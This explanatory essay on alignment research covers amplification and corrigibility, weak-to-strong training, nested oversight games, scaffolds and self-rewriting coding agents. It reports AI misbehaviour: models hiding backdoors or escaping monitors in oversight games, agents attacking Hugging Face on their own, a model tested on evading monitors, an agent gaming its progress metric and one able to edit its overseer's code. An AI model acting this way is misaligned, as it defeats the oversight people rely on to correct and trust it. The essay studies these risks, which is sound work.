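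The tasks were five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network with 64 nodes. In another, the agent saw a permutation of the numbers 1 to 64 and had to say where a number ends up after k applications. One can find the result of 64 applications by asking for the result of 32, and then asking where that number goes after another 32. The agent began by learning single applications, which need no help, and worked up to more.

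X learned all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers. Each question took about twice as much computation. Learning from correct answers required tens of millions of examples, while training X required only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. The second figure is the most encouraging in the paper, because a person could not provide tens of millions of answers.

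A short hand-written program took the place of a human overseer, so the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up real problems, as the paper explicitly states. The questions also had to cover every subquestion that might arise, which was easy here but would be a serious design problem elsewhere. A permutation puzzle also gives an agent no opportunity to be dishonest or to resist correction. The experiments support the claim that ability can grow in this way without an external score, but they did not test whether a safety property survives the process.

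### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and wrote a long summary of his objections in March 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018) published it that May with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real, but said Yudkowsky had misdescribed his views on them.

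One objection is that a system made of aligned parts may not itself be aligned. Yudkowsky borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a room who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room as a whole may converse in Chinese, but the person cannot use it to say which restaurants they like. A large team of assistants, each working for a day on a fragment of a problem, could be in the same position. If the team designs something that no member understands, the members' good intentions cannot influence the design.

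His test case was an agent that starts with arithmetic and can learn algebra within its one day of work. He asked how a team of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. Either some members come to understand calculus, which he thought impossible in the time, or they blindly operate a larger program that understands it, and that program could have any aims.

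Christiano agreed that a system of aligned parts can be misaligned, and said that his argument did not assume otherwise. He attributed misalignment to particular optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search hard for whatever scores well, and wrote that "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens." He wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat the process. Zhu gives an example of the failure Christiano had to avoid, in which nobody intends harm. An operator wants more revenue for YouTube, one group of agents sets the subgoal of more views, and another group achieves it by counting every view three times.

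The other main objection is that training produces inexact imitations, and the type of error matters. Yudkowsky thought that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as the person, which he called a real insight. An agent that behaves just like Christiano but is slightly less intelligent is probably safe too, but one that people simply cannot distinguish from Christiano could have any flaw that people are unable to detect. His example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test that the program works, but much harder to be sure that it was not also designed to send out phone signals by manipulating the computer's memory.

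These errors might also grow when imitations are combined. Let D be the imperfection the scheme tolerates. The first distilled agent is a D-imitation of a person. The next agent imitates a team of D-imitations, also with imperfection D, so Yudkowsky called it a DD-imitation. He would have taken a practical interest in the scheme if he had believed, among other things, that goodness survives both steps. If each step kept 99% of it, the decline would follow the earlier toy model, but he had no reason to think the losses would be that small or regular. Slightly wrong answers can combine into a very wrong one if a clever process selects for the errors.

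He added that imitation is harder than it sounds. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI may have to be more capable than people to imitate them faithfully, and developers would need to trust this AI before the chain began.

Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation, and said he had never planned to. He hoped to handle hidden flaws in two other ways. The first was informed oversight, in which a stronger overseer inspects a weaker agent's thinking, for example by sharing some of the agent's weights with a model that generates explanations. The second was reliability, which meant searching for situations in which the agent would behave badly, or finding enough evidence that there are none. The imitations could then "mess up all over the place" without trying to do harm. He would largely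 give up on the approach if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky thought that alignment passes automatically from parts to wholes, or that exact imitation is available. Both thought a scheme that runs a million times more slowly than its competitors is useless, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was probably fatal. They disagreed about whether people can break difficult thinking into steps that an overseer understands. Christiano thought that, given enough time, people converge on good enough answers to the questions they face, so a long chain of understood steps can reach almost any answer. Yudkowsky thought that real advances involve ideas that do not fit into any of the pieces, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

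Zhu makes the optimistic case with a calculation. It assumes that someone with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years starting from arithmetic, and that a person 20 points lower needs 100 years for each year of the cleverer person's progress. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100^3 years, or two billion. Amplification would have to supply the equivalent of all that time. Yudkowsky disputed steps like the one from 140 to 120. If there is a threshold below which no amount of time is enough, the multiplication does not apply. Christiano believed that such a threshold exists but put it within the human range, with chimpanzees below it and most people above.

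They also disagreed about the alternatives. Christiano thought that hidden flaws and harmful optimisation would affect any approach based on machine learning, and that work on tiling agents only postponed these problems. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce a powerful, aligned AI unless people already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano wanted to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running experiments on them.

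### Corrigibility as the property to pass on

Zhu's FAQ also describes a chain of well-meaning assistants, each delegating to the next, in which the hundredth may be working on a badly distorted version of the original request. Christiano therefore aimed to preserve what he called corrigibility, rather than a detailed copy of what people want. Corrigibility here means trying to help while being extremely cautious about whether one is really helping. A corrigible agent asks its overseer when it is unsure.

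He suspected that this property had a simple core, so that an agent could learn it without knowing much about human values, and that it repaired itself. An agent that worries about its own mistakes will want to find more of them, and should help to make its successor at least as careful. In the toy model, the agents in the chain would then supply the repair rate r themselves, and the level could recover from a loss without anyone intervening. An agent would need to be corrigible enough to begin with, since one far below the threshold would not want to find its mistakes.

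Christiano hoped that corrigibility could be learned and would not decay like everything else, but he thought this hope still needed a theory to support it. If either part proved false, he would become much more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

In an online exchange with Christiano, a critic argued that the induction did not ensure that a corrigible team would notice when distillation had gone wrong. Christiano had asked for guarantees that the team performs well on average and that it never works against its overseer. A team could meet both and be excellent at testing agents in general, yet still miss a flaw in the one agent it is about to release. Christiano replied that the team should test the current agent repeatedly. Failing on that agent would then lower the team's average, and if one test in ten is faulty, the other nine may still expose the problem. The critic pointed out that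 a team could fail a thousand times in a row and still meet a guarantee about its average. Christiano conceded the point and relied instead on testing being easy enough that a team would learn to do it well.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested weak supervision without amplification. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they used a weak model to train a much stronger one directly. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI whose work people cannot judge. This might succeed because a large model has already learned a great deal from pretraining, its first round of training on text. The weak model's supervision may only need to indicate the intended task, and the strong model can then apply what it has already learned.

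The experiment has three parts. The team trains a small model on correct answers and has it label new examples, with its mistakes left in. A large model then learns from these labels. For comparison, another copy of the large model learns from correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

With a teacher at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only copies its teacher has a PGR of 0.

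Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by up to seven orders of magnitude. The student nearly always outperformed its teacher, but the size of the gain depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even with the weakest teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the weakest teachers, could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, and fell as the student grew. On the third task, predicting which of several chatbot responses people would prefer, the PGR was usually about 10%. This task is the closest of the three to real oversight, because developers use models trained on it to supply the rewards for a chatbot's training.

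The students also learned their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, and when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy rose at first and then fell as training continued. With unlimited data, a student trained this way should copy its teacher exactly, including the errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is surprising and somewhat reassuring.

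Results on the language tasks improved greatly when an added training term rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This does not obviously help with safety. Favoring the student's answers over the teacher's improves accuracy when the student's are better and it aims to answer correctly, but the same confidence would be undesirable in a student with bad aims.

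Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, in which the weakest model taught the strongest through two models of intermediate size, each teaching the next. On chess puzzles this worked clearly better than having the weakest model teach the strongest directly, especially for larger students. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on preference prediction, the task most like oversight. This pattern makes sense given the earlier results, because short steps help when the PGR falls sharply as the gap between teacher and student widens, as it did in chess, and add little when the gap hardly matters.

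Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their setup is easier than the real problem. People wrote the pretraining text, so it already contained human-level answers for the student to draw on, while superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out. Also, a future AI will probably have a very good model of what people say, so it could easily learn to tell its supervisors what they would have said themselves. The students in these experiments had no such model of a small network's errors. A further limitation is that PGR measures accuracy, and none of the students had a reason to conceal what it knew, so a high PGR is weak evidence of how an agent with such a reason would behave.

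Later theory fits these findings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the teacher and the training objective. The teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and the student must not train on its labels for too long. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, so a student that always agrees with its teacher has no guaranteed gain. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since a student could also disagree because it is wrong.

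Other researchers have tried the method on image recognition and reasoning, or combined it with debate. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also cites studies of cases where the data change after training, or where a misleading feature correlates with the right answer. Both conditions are likely in a chain of successors, because each new agent will meet situations that its teacher never labelled.

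### How many steps a chain of overseers should have

A weak teacher may fail because its student is much more capable, but the student may also be working against it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled this second case as a contest between a Guard that oversees and a Houdini that tries to evade oversight. They then calculated the results of nested scalable oversight, a chain in which a trusted Guard oversees a stronger Houdini, which becomes the trusted Guard for the next step.

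The model uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini H in a particular game, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues also gave each language model a general rating, using its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assumed that as general rating increases, skill in a game is flat at first, then rises in a straight line, and is flat again once a model has mastered the game. A simple counting game showed this pattern. Oversight depends on the slope for each side, which measures how much skill at guarding or escaping increases with general rating.

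They measured this in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. Both sides improved with general ability, the villagers faster.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. On the main set of questions, better judges did better, and better debaters gained nothing. On one of the other sets, neither side improved much.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program, and the Guard inspects the code. More capable Houdinis gained much more than more capable Guards. This was because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot.
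- In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from its company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the outcome. Better monitors won more often, but better escapers did not.

For the chain, suppose the strongest Houdini's general rating is Δ points above the first Guard's, and n equal steps cover the gap. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Adding a step makes each contest easier but adds another chance to fail.

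An invented case shows the balance. Let skill rise point for point with general rating on both sides, and let guarding be the easier task, so that a Guard has an advantage of 600 points over a Houdini of equal general ability. With Δ = 1,000, the Houdini leads by 1000/n − 600 points at each step:

| Number of steps | Chance at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
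| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 6 | 92% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |

Six steps are best here. When the Guard's advantage is very large, the best number approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points. But if the Guard has no advantage, one step is best and the chance of success is only 0.3%, because splitting the distance only gives the Houdini more attempts. A chain can only extend an advantage that the overseer already has. Christiano's scheme also requires the overseer to have an advantage, and he uses amplification to provide it.

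Engels and colleagues put their measured slopes into the model to estimate the chance of success. With a difference of 400 points in general rating and the best number of steps, it was 9.4% in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The chances were lower still for Houdinis further above the first Guard.

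If an organisation repeats such a chain at regular intervals, and any failure is permanent, the probability that it still has control shrinks exponentially, as in the earlier toy model without repair. The failure rates estimated from these games are far above the 1% assumed in that model.

These numbers may not be reliable forecasts. The models were instructed to deceive, and a model that had acquired that goal in training might behave differently. The programs in Backdoor Code were short, but real attacks can spread over many files. Engels and colleagues measured single contests and extrapolated to chains by assuming the steps were independent, which is as doubtful here as in the toy model.

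The calculation is also generous because it counts a Guard's victory as a completed step, after which the defeated Houdini serves as the next trusted Guard. But a Guard that finds a backdoor has learned only that the programmer can't be trusted. Someone still has to turn that programmer into a reliable overseer, and none of the four games includes that work.

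## Scaffolds around language models, 2022 to 2026

Christiano's amplification scheme needs software that sends pieces of a task to copies of a model and collects the results. Programmers began writing similar software for everyday purposes in about 2022, and it came to be called a "scaffold". AISafety.info's *What is scaffolding* describes the metaphor as people putting up structures around a building, which represents the model. It says the origin of the usage is unclear but cites an early example in *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a visual tool for chaining prompts. A software scaffold stays in place for as long as the agent runs, unlike the wooden form that Omohundro's masons remove once the arch stands.

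Many engineers now prefer the word "harness" to "scaffold". According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some authors use "scaffold" only for material prepared before the model runs, such as standing instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that runs the model. This distinction is hard to maintain because the harness keeps rebuilding and extending that material while the agent works. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

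### One coding task, step by step

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built a scaffold for fixing bugs in existing programs. One of their examples concerns a file of 3,093 lines that solves a type of equation. The code needs to check that all the powers in an equation are the same, and it doesn't. A run goes roughly like this:

1. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the bug report, general instructions, documentation for the available commands and, optionally, a worked example.
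2. The model replies with a "thought", which may include a plan, and one command. Early on, the command is usually a search for the relevant code.
3. The model can only produce text, so the scaffold extracts the command and runs it. A search returns at most 50 results. If there are more, the scaffold withholds them and suggests a narrower search.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Once the model has opened the file, it sees up to 100 lines at a time. In the example, it writes that the code needs the missing check and replaces lines 404 to 407.
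5. A linter, which is a program that finds formal errors in code, examines the edit. If the edit is invalid, the scaffold discards it, shows the model the error and asks for another try.
6. The model remembers nothing between calls, so the scaffold sends it the history each time. To save space, the scaffold shortens every result except the last five to a single line.
7. The loop stops when the model submits its work or has used up its budget of $4, in which case the scaffold submits whatever edits exist.

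GPT-4 Turbo fixed 54 of 300 real bugs (18%) with this scaffold, compared with 11% with an ordinary command line. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the scaffold at a time. The score fell to 10.3% without the editing command and to 15% when the model was given the full history instead of a shortened one. A search tool that showed results one by one, as many tools for people do, lowered the score to 12%, below the 15.7% the model reached with no search tool. The model went through every result, which used up its budget.

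A calculation with invented numbers shows why checks and retries help so much. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checks, it completes 0.95^20, or 36%, of its tasks. If a check catches every error and allows one more try, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05^2 = 0.9975, and the agent completes 95% of its tasks. Real gains are smaller, because checks miss errors and a model often repeats its mistake on the retry.

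### Where the parts came from

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the alternation of thought, action and result. Some earlier models reasoned in writing, a technique called chain of thought, and others issued commands. ReAct combined the two by enlarging the agent's set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. An action in L is a thought, which changes nothing in the outside world but becomes part of the text the model reads before its next action.

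ReAct beat plain chain of thought at checking factual claims, 60.9% to 56.3%, but did slightly worse on questions that require combining several facts. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of answers to these questions by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct, which could look things up. But ReAct made more reasoning errors and often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

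*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added memory between attempts. After a failure, a model writes a short note about what went wrong, and the scaffold puts the note into the prompt for the next try. The scaffold usually keeps only one to three notes, and the model's weights stay the same. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, an agent with these notes eventually completed 130, while a ReAct agent without them stopped improving after six or seven tries. In a typical error, the ReAct agent continued for many steps as if it had picked up an object when it hadn't.

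AutoGPT ran the loop from a broad goal. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, released it on 30 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). A chatbot user has to write a prompt at every stage of a long task, but AutoGPT had GPT-4 write its own next prompt based on what it had done and seen so far. According to AISafety.info, some people expected such scaffolds to quickly turn existing models into general AI, which did not happen.

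SWE-agent contributed a set of tools designed for a model rather than a person. The basic ReAct loop has remained common. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and found that seven relied mainly on this loop. The others used methods ranging from a fixed series of steps without feedback to a tree search over possible courses of action. *SkVM* (2026) points out that scaffolds also differ in whether they can start helper agents that work in parallel.

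### One model, two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how much a scaffold can matter to a current model. The tests used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

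These two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results allow a comparison at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by about 36 points at the highest setting and by more at every other setting. Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at any setting with the Standard harness. Runs with the Provider Adapter were also cheaper at every setting. *AI4AI at Test-Time* had found that scaffolds help strong models less, but this result is a large exception.

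The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differed mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward, and anyone can read them. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the earlier part with a summary ("compaction"). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as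 much output.

ARC Prize compares models by their Standard results because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, so a difference between two scores reflects the models rather than features that one company built for its own product. ARC Prize also believes that a future general AI should be able to manage with its own notes. OpenAI prefers tests that use the settings in its products, since its customers get those settings. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable. The higher score also seems more useful for a safety assessment, because finding out what harm an agent could do requires testing it at its strongest.

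The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had used a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra still scored about 55 points higher than Sol, so the model itself had also improved greatly. The games have fixed rules and a clear end, and they reward a good memory, so a change of harness may matter less on other tasks.

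### The case for readable scaffolds

Christiano argued in 2023 that, at any given level of capability, AI would be safer if developers put more of their effort into scaffolds and less into larger models. His reasoning resembles the case for amplification. An agent such as AutoGPT pursues a goal by taking steps that a person would rate highly, based on their understanding of the goal. It writes these steps in ordinary language, so people can see what it is doing and intervene at many points. Developers also don't have to reduce the goal to a numerical score, which an agent might learn to exploit.

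He also thought that a good scaffold would let people reach a given capability with weaker models. He believed that a model was more likely to deceive its developers if it was more complex and if its training optimised it more as a single whole. A system that people assembled from simpler parts would be less likely to do so, and he thought such agents were the most plausible way to turn systems weaker than humans into trusted ones stronger than humans. He was less sure that improving agents was good overall, because success would attract more investment in AI.

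The engineer Eric Drexler had reached a related conclusion in 2019 with his model of comprehensive AI services. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task and limited resources, such as translating a text or designing a component. Developing new services could itself be a service. No single agent with long-term goals would have to run them all, and people could inspect or replace each service separately.

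Scaffolds only partly fit Drexler's picture. The search tool and the linter in SWE-agent are limited services in his sense, but the model that controls how they are used is general-purpose. In many scaffolds, as in ELITE, one model also fills several roles, so the same flaws affect each role. And once a loop keeps calling services in pursuit of a broad goal, the whole system can act like the long-term agent that Drexler hoped would be unnecessary.

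### Does the text show the reasoning?

The case for readable scaffolds assumes that the written plan determines the agent's actions. AISafety.info makes this case but adds that most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network, in large arrays of numbers that people cannot yet interpret.

Some early results suggest that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reaches a decision. In Yao and colleagues' sample, 14% of the correct answers from chain of thought contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% for ReAct. The model presumably reached these answers in some way that the text did not show. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that ReAct's success depended on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on mixing thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained.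 This evidence comes from models that learned the format from a few examples, and it may not hold for later models, whose developers train them to reason in writing before they answer.

In these later models, the text probably matters, because the model reads what it has written before it writes more. People have also found the text useful to read. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that the agents' written reasoning was one of the only ways for OpenAI and outside evaluators to reconstruct what had happened.

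He was speaking to Jeremy Kahn of Fortune about a design that could make such reading harder. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* that part of Astra uses a "looped" design. An ordinary model passes its data through each layer of the network once for each piece of text it produces, while a looped one passes the data through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. Each pass can do some reasoning that never appears in words. The design is attractive because studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

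Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra launched, states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and the overview does not attribute the difficulty to the looped design. OpenAI also reports that Astra keeps to safety restrictions better than its predecessor did. If both findings are right, one safety property got worse while another improved in the same update, so a developer who tracks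 only one could miss the change in the other. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper co-written by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

Scaffolds can also reduce readability. ARC Prize cannot see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter retains, so this higher-scoring harness gives outside testers less insight into how the model got its scores. Even under the Standard harness, Astra wrote its notes in its own dense shorthand, with entries like "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize could interpret these, but an overseer would need patience to read thousands of them.

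A scaffold still records every command it runs, however opaque the model's thinking is. People can see from this record that an agent deleted a file, and can often stop it from deleting another, but they may not be able to tell whether the deletion was a mistake.

### Capability that arrives after testing

A company usually tests a model before release, but users can go on building better scaffolds for years, so the tests may underestimate what the model will eventually do. BlueDot cites a survey in which various improvements made after training, including scaffolds, raised benchmark scores by the same amount as training with 5 to 20 times the compute would have. This is a problem for laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, because a smaller model with a good scaffold can match one above the limit.

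*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* notes that even an official update to the scaffold can change which tools an agent has or when its loop stops. An earlier safety result may therefore no longer apply, even though the model is the same. AISafety.info recommends that testers put serious effort into their own scaffolds, so that they find a model's hidden abilities before its users do. This helps, but testers can't try a scaffold that nobody has invented yet. Some agents now also rewrite their own scaffolds, which shortens the time between a test and the next change.

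Christiano saw the delay as a reason to work on scaffolds early and publish the findings. If developers neglected scaffolds, easy improvements would pile up, and a small investment could later produce a sudden jump in capability. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because fewer easy improvements would be left to find, though he considered a wide range of other values plausible. He also thought extra time would be worth more later, when AI systems are more dangerous.

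### Gains that move into the weights

Critics of Christiano's argument doubted that developers would leave the planning in the scaffold. They expected developers to train models on long tasks from start to finish and reward them for the result. The models would then learn to do internally what the scaffold had made them do in writing.

ReAct already contained a small example of this. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 successful runs by a large model and trained smaller models on them. On questions that combine several facts, a trained model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, then did better than a 62-billion-parameter model using any of the prompting methods. With the same training, the 62-billion-parameter model beat prompted models with 540 billion. The trained models still wrote out their thoughts, so the training moved a skill into the weights without hiding the reasoning. The method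 doesn't guarantee this, however, and a developer who wants faster answers could train a model on the final answers alone.

Models and scaffolds are also developed together. OpenAI trains its models the same way it runs them in its products, with their private reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. Part of Astra's advantage with the Provider Adapter may therefore come from training with that kind of memory. If so, the scaffold alone does not account for the 36 points at the highest setting.

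Christiano expected developers to take this step, since distillation had been part of his own scheme from the start. He wanted them to control what the training rewards. If an overseer rates each step by whether it makes sense to a person, the model is less likely to develop a method that nobody understands than if only the final result counts. He thought this would be more competitive than simple imitation but still saw a good chance that it would not be competitive enough.

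## Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, 2023 to 2026

A scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent that can write software can also rewrite its own scaffold. Since 2023 researchers have built systems that do this repeatedly while the base model's weights stay fixed. Most of these systems test the rewritten agent on a set of programming tasks and count how many it solves, whereas the original Gödel machine would have accepted a rewrite only after proving that it helped.

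### From a separate designer to an agent that edits itself

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. Since the improver is also a program, the researchers could run it on itself. They rated each new improver by how well it improved programs for small algorithmic problems, such as working out a hidden rule from examples that contain errors. With GPT-4, successive improvers got better on average, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse. STOP passes on a procedure for improving programs, but the procedure handles only short programs, not general software work.

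Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, followed in 2024. Its "meta-agent" reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, uses them to write a new agent, and adds that agent to the archive. The meta-agent never changes, so finding better agents does not make it better at designing them. *RSI-Env* calls this arrangement "Teacher". The meta-agent can edit only one function of each agent, in a small programming language made for the purpose.

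Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, removed the separate designer. In each round their system, SICA, tests the newest agent and stores the results. The best agent so far then looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and makes it in its own code, which gives the next version. "Best" means the highest value of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

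where cost and time are averages per task. (A task that runs out of time gets half its value.) To take an invented case, an agent that scores 60% at $2 and 150 seconds per task has U = 0.625. One that scores 70% at $6 and 270 seconds has U = 0.475, so the less accurate agent becomes the parent.

The formula has no term for safety. SICA did begin with an overseer, a second model that watched for loops and departures from the task and could cancel a run, but the agent could edit the overseer's code.

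Over 15 rounds, SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that people have checked, rose unevenly from 17% to a peak of 53%. It was 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but its successors soon wrote tools for editing part of a file. A later version added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming puzzles, the score rose from 65% to 71%, or about three more questions out of 50.

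### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always builds on its best agent. This can waste a useful idea if the agent that has it scores badly for some other reason. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps weaker versions too and lets any of them become a parent. Its loop is as follows:

1. Test the initial coding agent on benchmark tasks and store it in the archive with its results.
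2. Pick a parent at random from the archive, favouring agents that solve more tasks and have fewer children. Every agent that still has room to improve keeps some chance of selection.
3. Take the record of a task that the parent failed and derive from it a general change to the scaffold.
4. Have the parent make this change in a copy of its own code.
5. Check that the resulting child runs and can still edit code. If it can't, discard it.
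6. Test the child on benchmark tasks and add it to the archive, even if it does worse than its parent.
7. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

With this loop, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, and the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One agent in these experiments also gamed the metric meant to measure its progress, a problem covered later with the safety experiments.

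The archive keeps every working version but doesn't mark which updates were bad. An agent that solves more tasks but refuses fewer harmful requests would count as an improvement in this loop and be more likely to become a parent.

### Choosing a parent by its descendants

An agent that solves many tasks may still be poor at producing good successors. Wang and colleagues observed this and designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a possible parent by its clade, a term from biology for an individual and all its descendants.

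The rule appears in compact form in the work of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, who built on it. Let S be the number of tests that members of the clade have passed and F the number they have failed. For each possible parent, the program draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F))

and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A beta distribution covers the values from 0 to 1. Here it is centred near the clade's success rate and gets narrower as tests accumulate, so a clade with a good record usually wins, but one with few tests occasionally draws a high number and gets a chance. The constant κ sets how much the draws vary.

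Here is an invented choice between two parents, with κ = 1:

| | Parent X | Parent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tests | 14 of 20 passed | 11 of 20 passed |
| Its descendants' tests | 10 of 30 passed | 22 of 30 passed |
| Whole clade | 24 of 50 passed | 33 of 50 passed |
| Distribution | Beta(25, 27) | Beta(34, 18) |
| Mean of the distribution | 0.48 | 0.65 |

With only these two candidates, Y has the higher draw about 97% of the time. If the program used only each parent's own tests, it would compare Beta(15, 7) with Beta(12, 10) and pick X about 83% of the time. X is the better programmer, but changes to X have mostly made it worse.

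The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides when to create an agent and when to test an existing one. It creates a new agent whenever N^α is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far. With α = 0.6, 200 tests allow about 24 agents and 800 tests about 55. Otherwise it runs one more test, choosing the agent by the same kind of draw but using only each agent's own record. Promising agents therefore get most of the tests, so the clade's total is weighted towards its better members.

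In both machines, people wrote the procedure for producing a new version, and the agents cannot change it. Hyperagents, a 2026 system by another team that included Zhang and Clune, combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications into one program, all of which the system can edit. As in STOP, a version can then pass on a better way of making changes, but Hyperagents does this in a full agent. This seems most useful outside programming, because learning to program better probably also helps an agent rewrite itself, while there is no obvious reason that learning to review papers better would.

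### From 50.8% to 93.3% with the same weights

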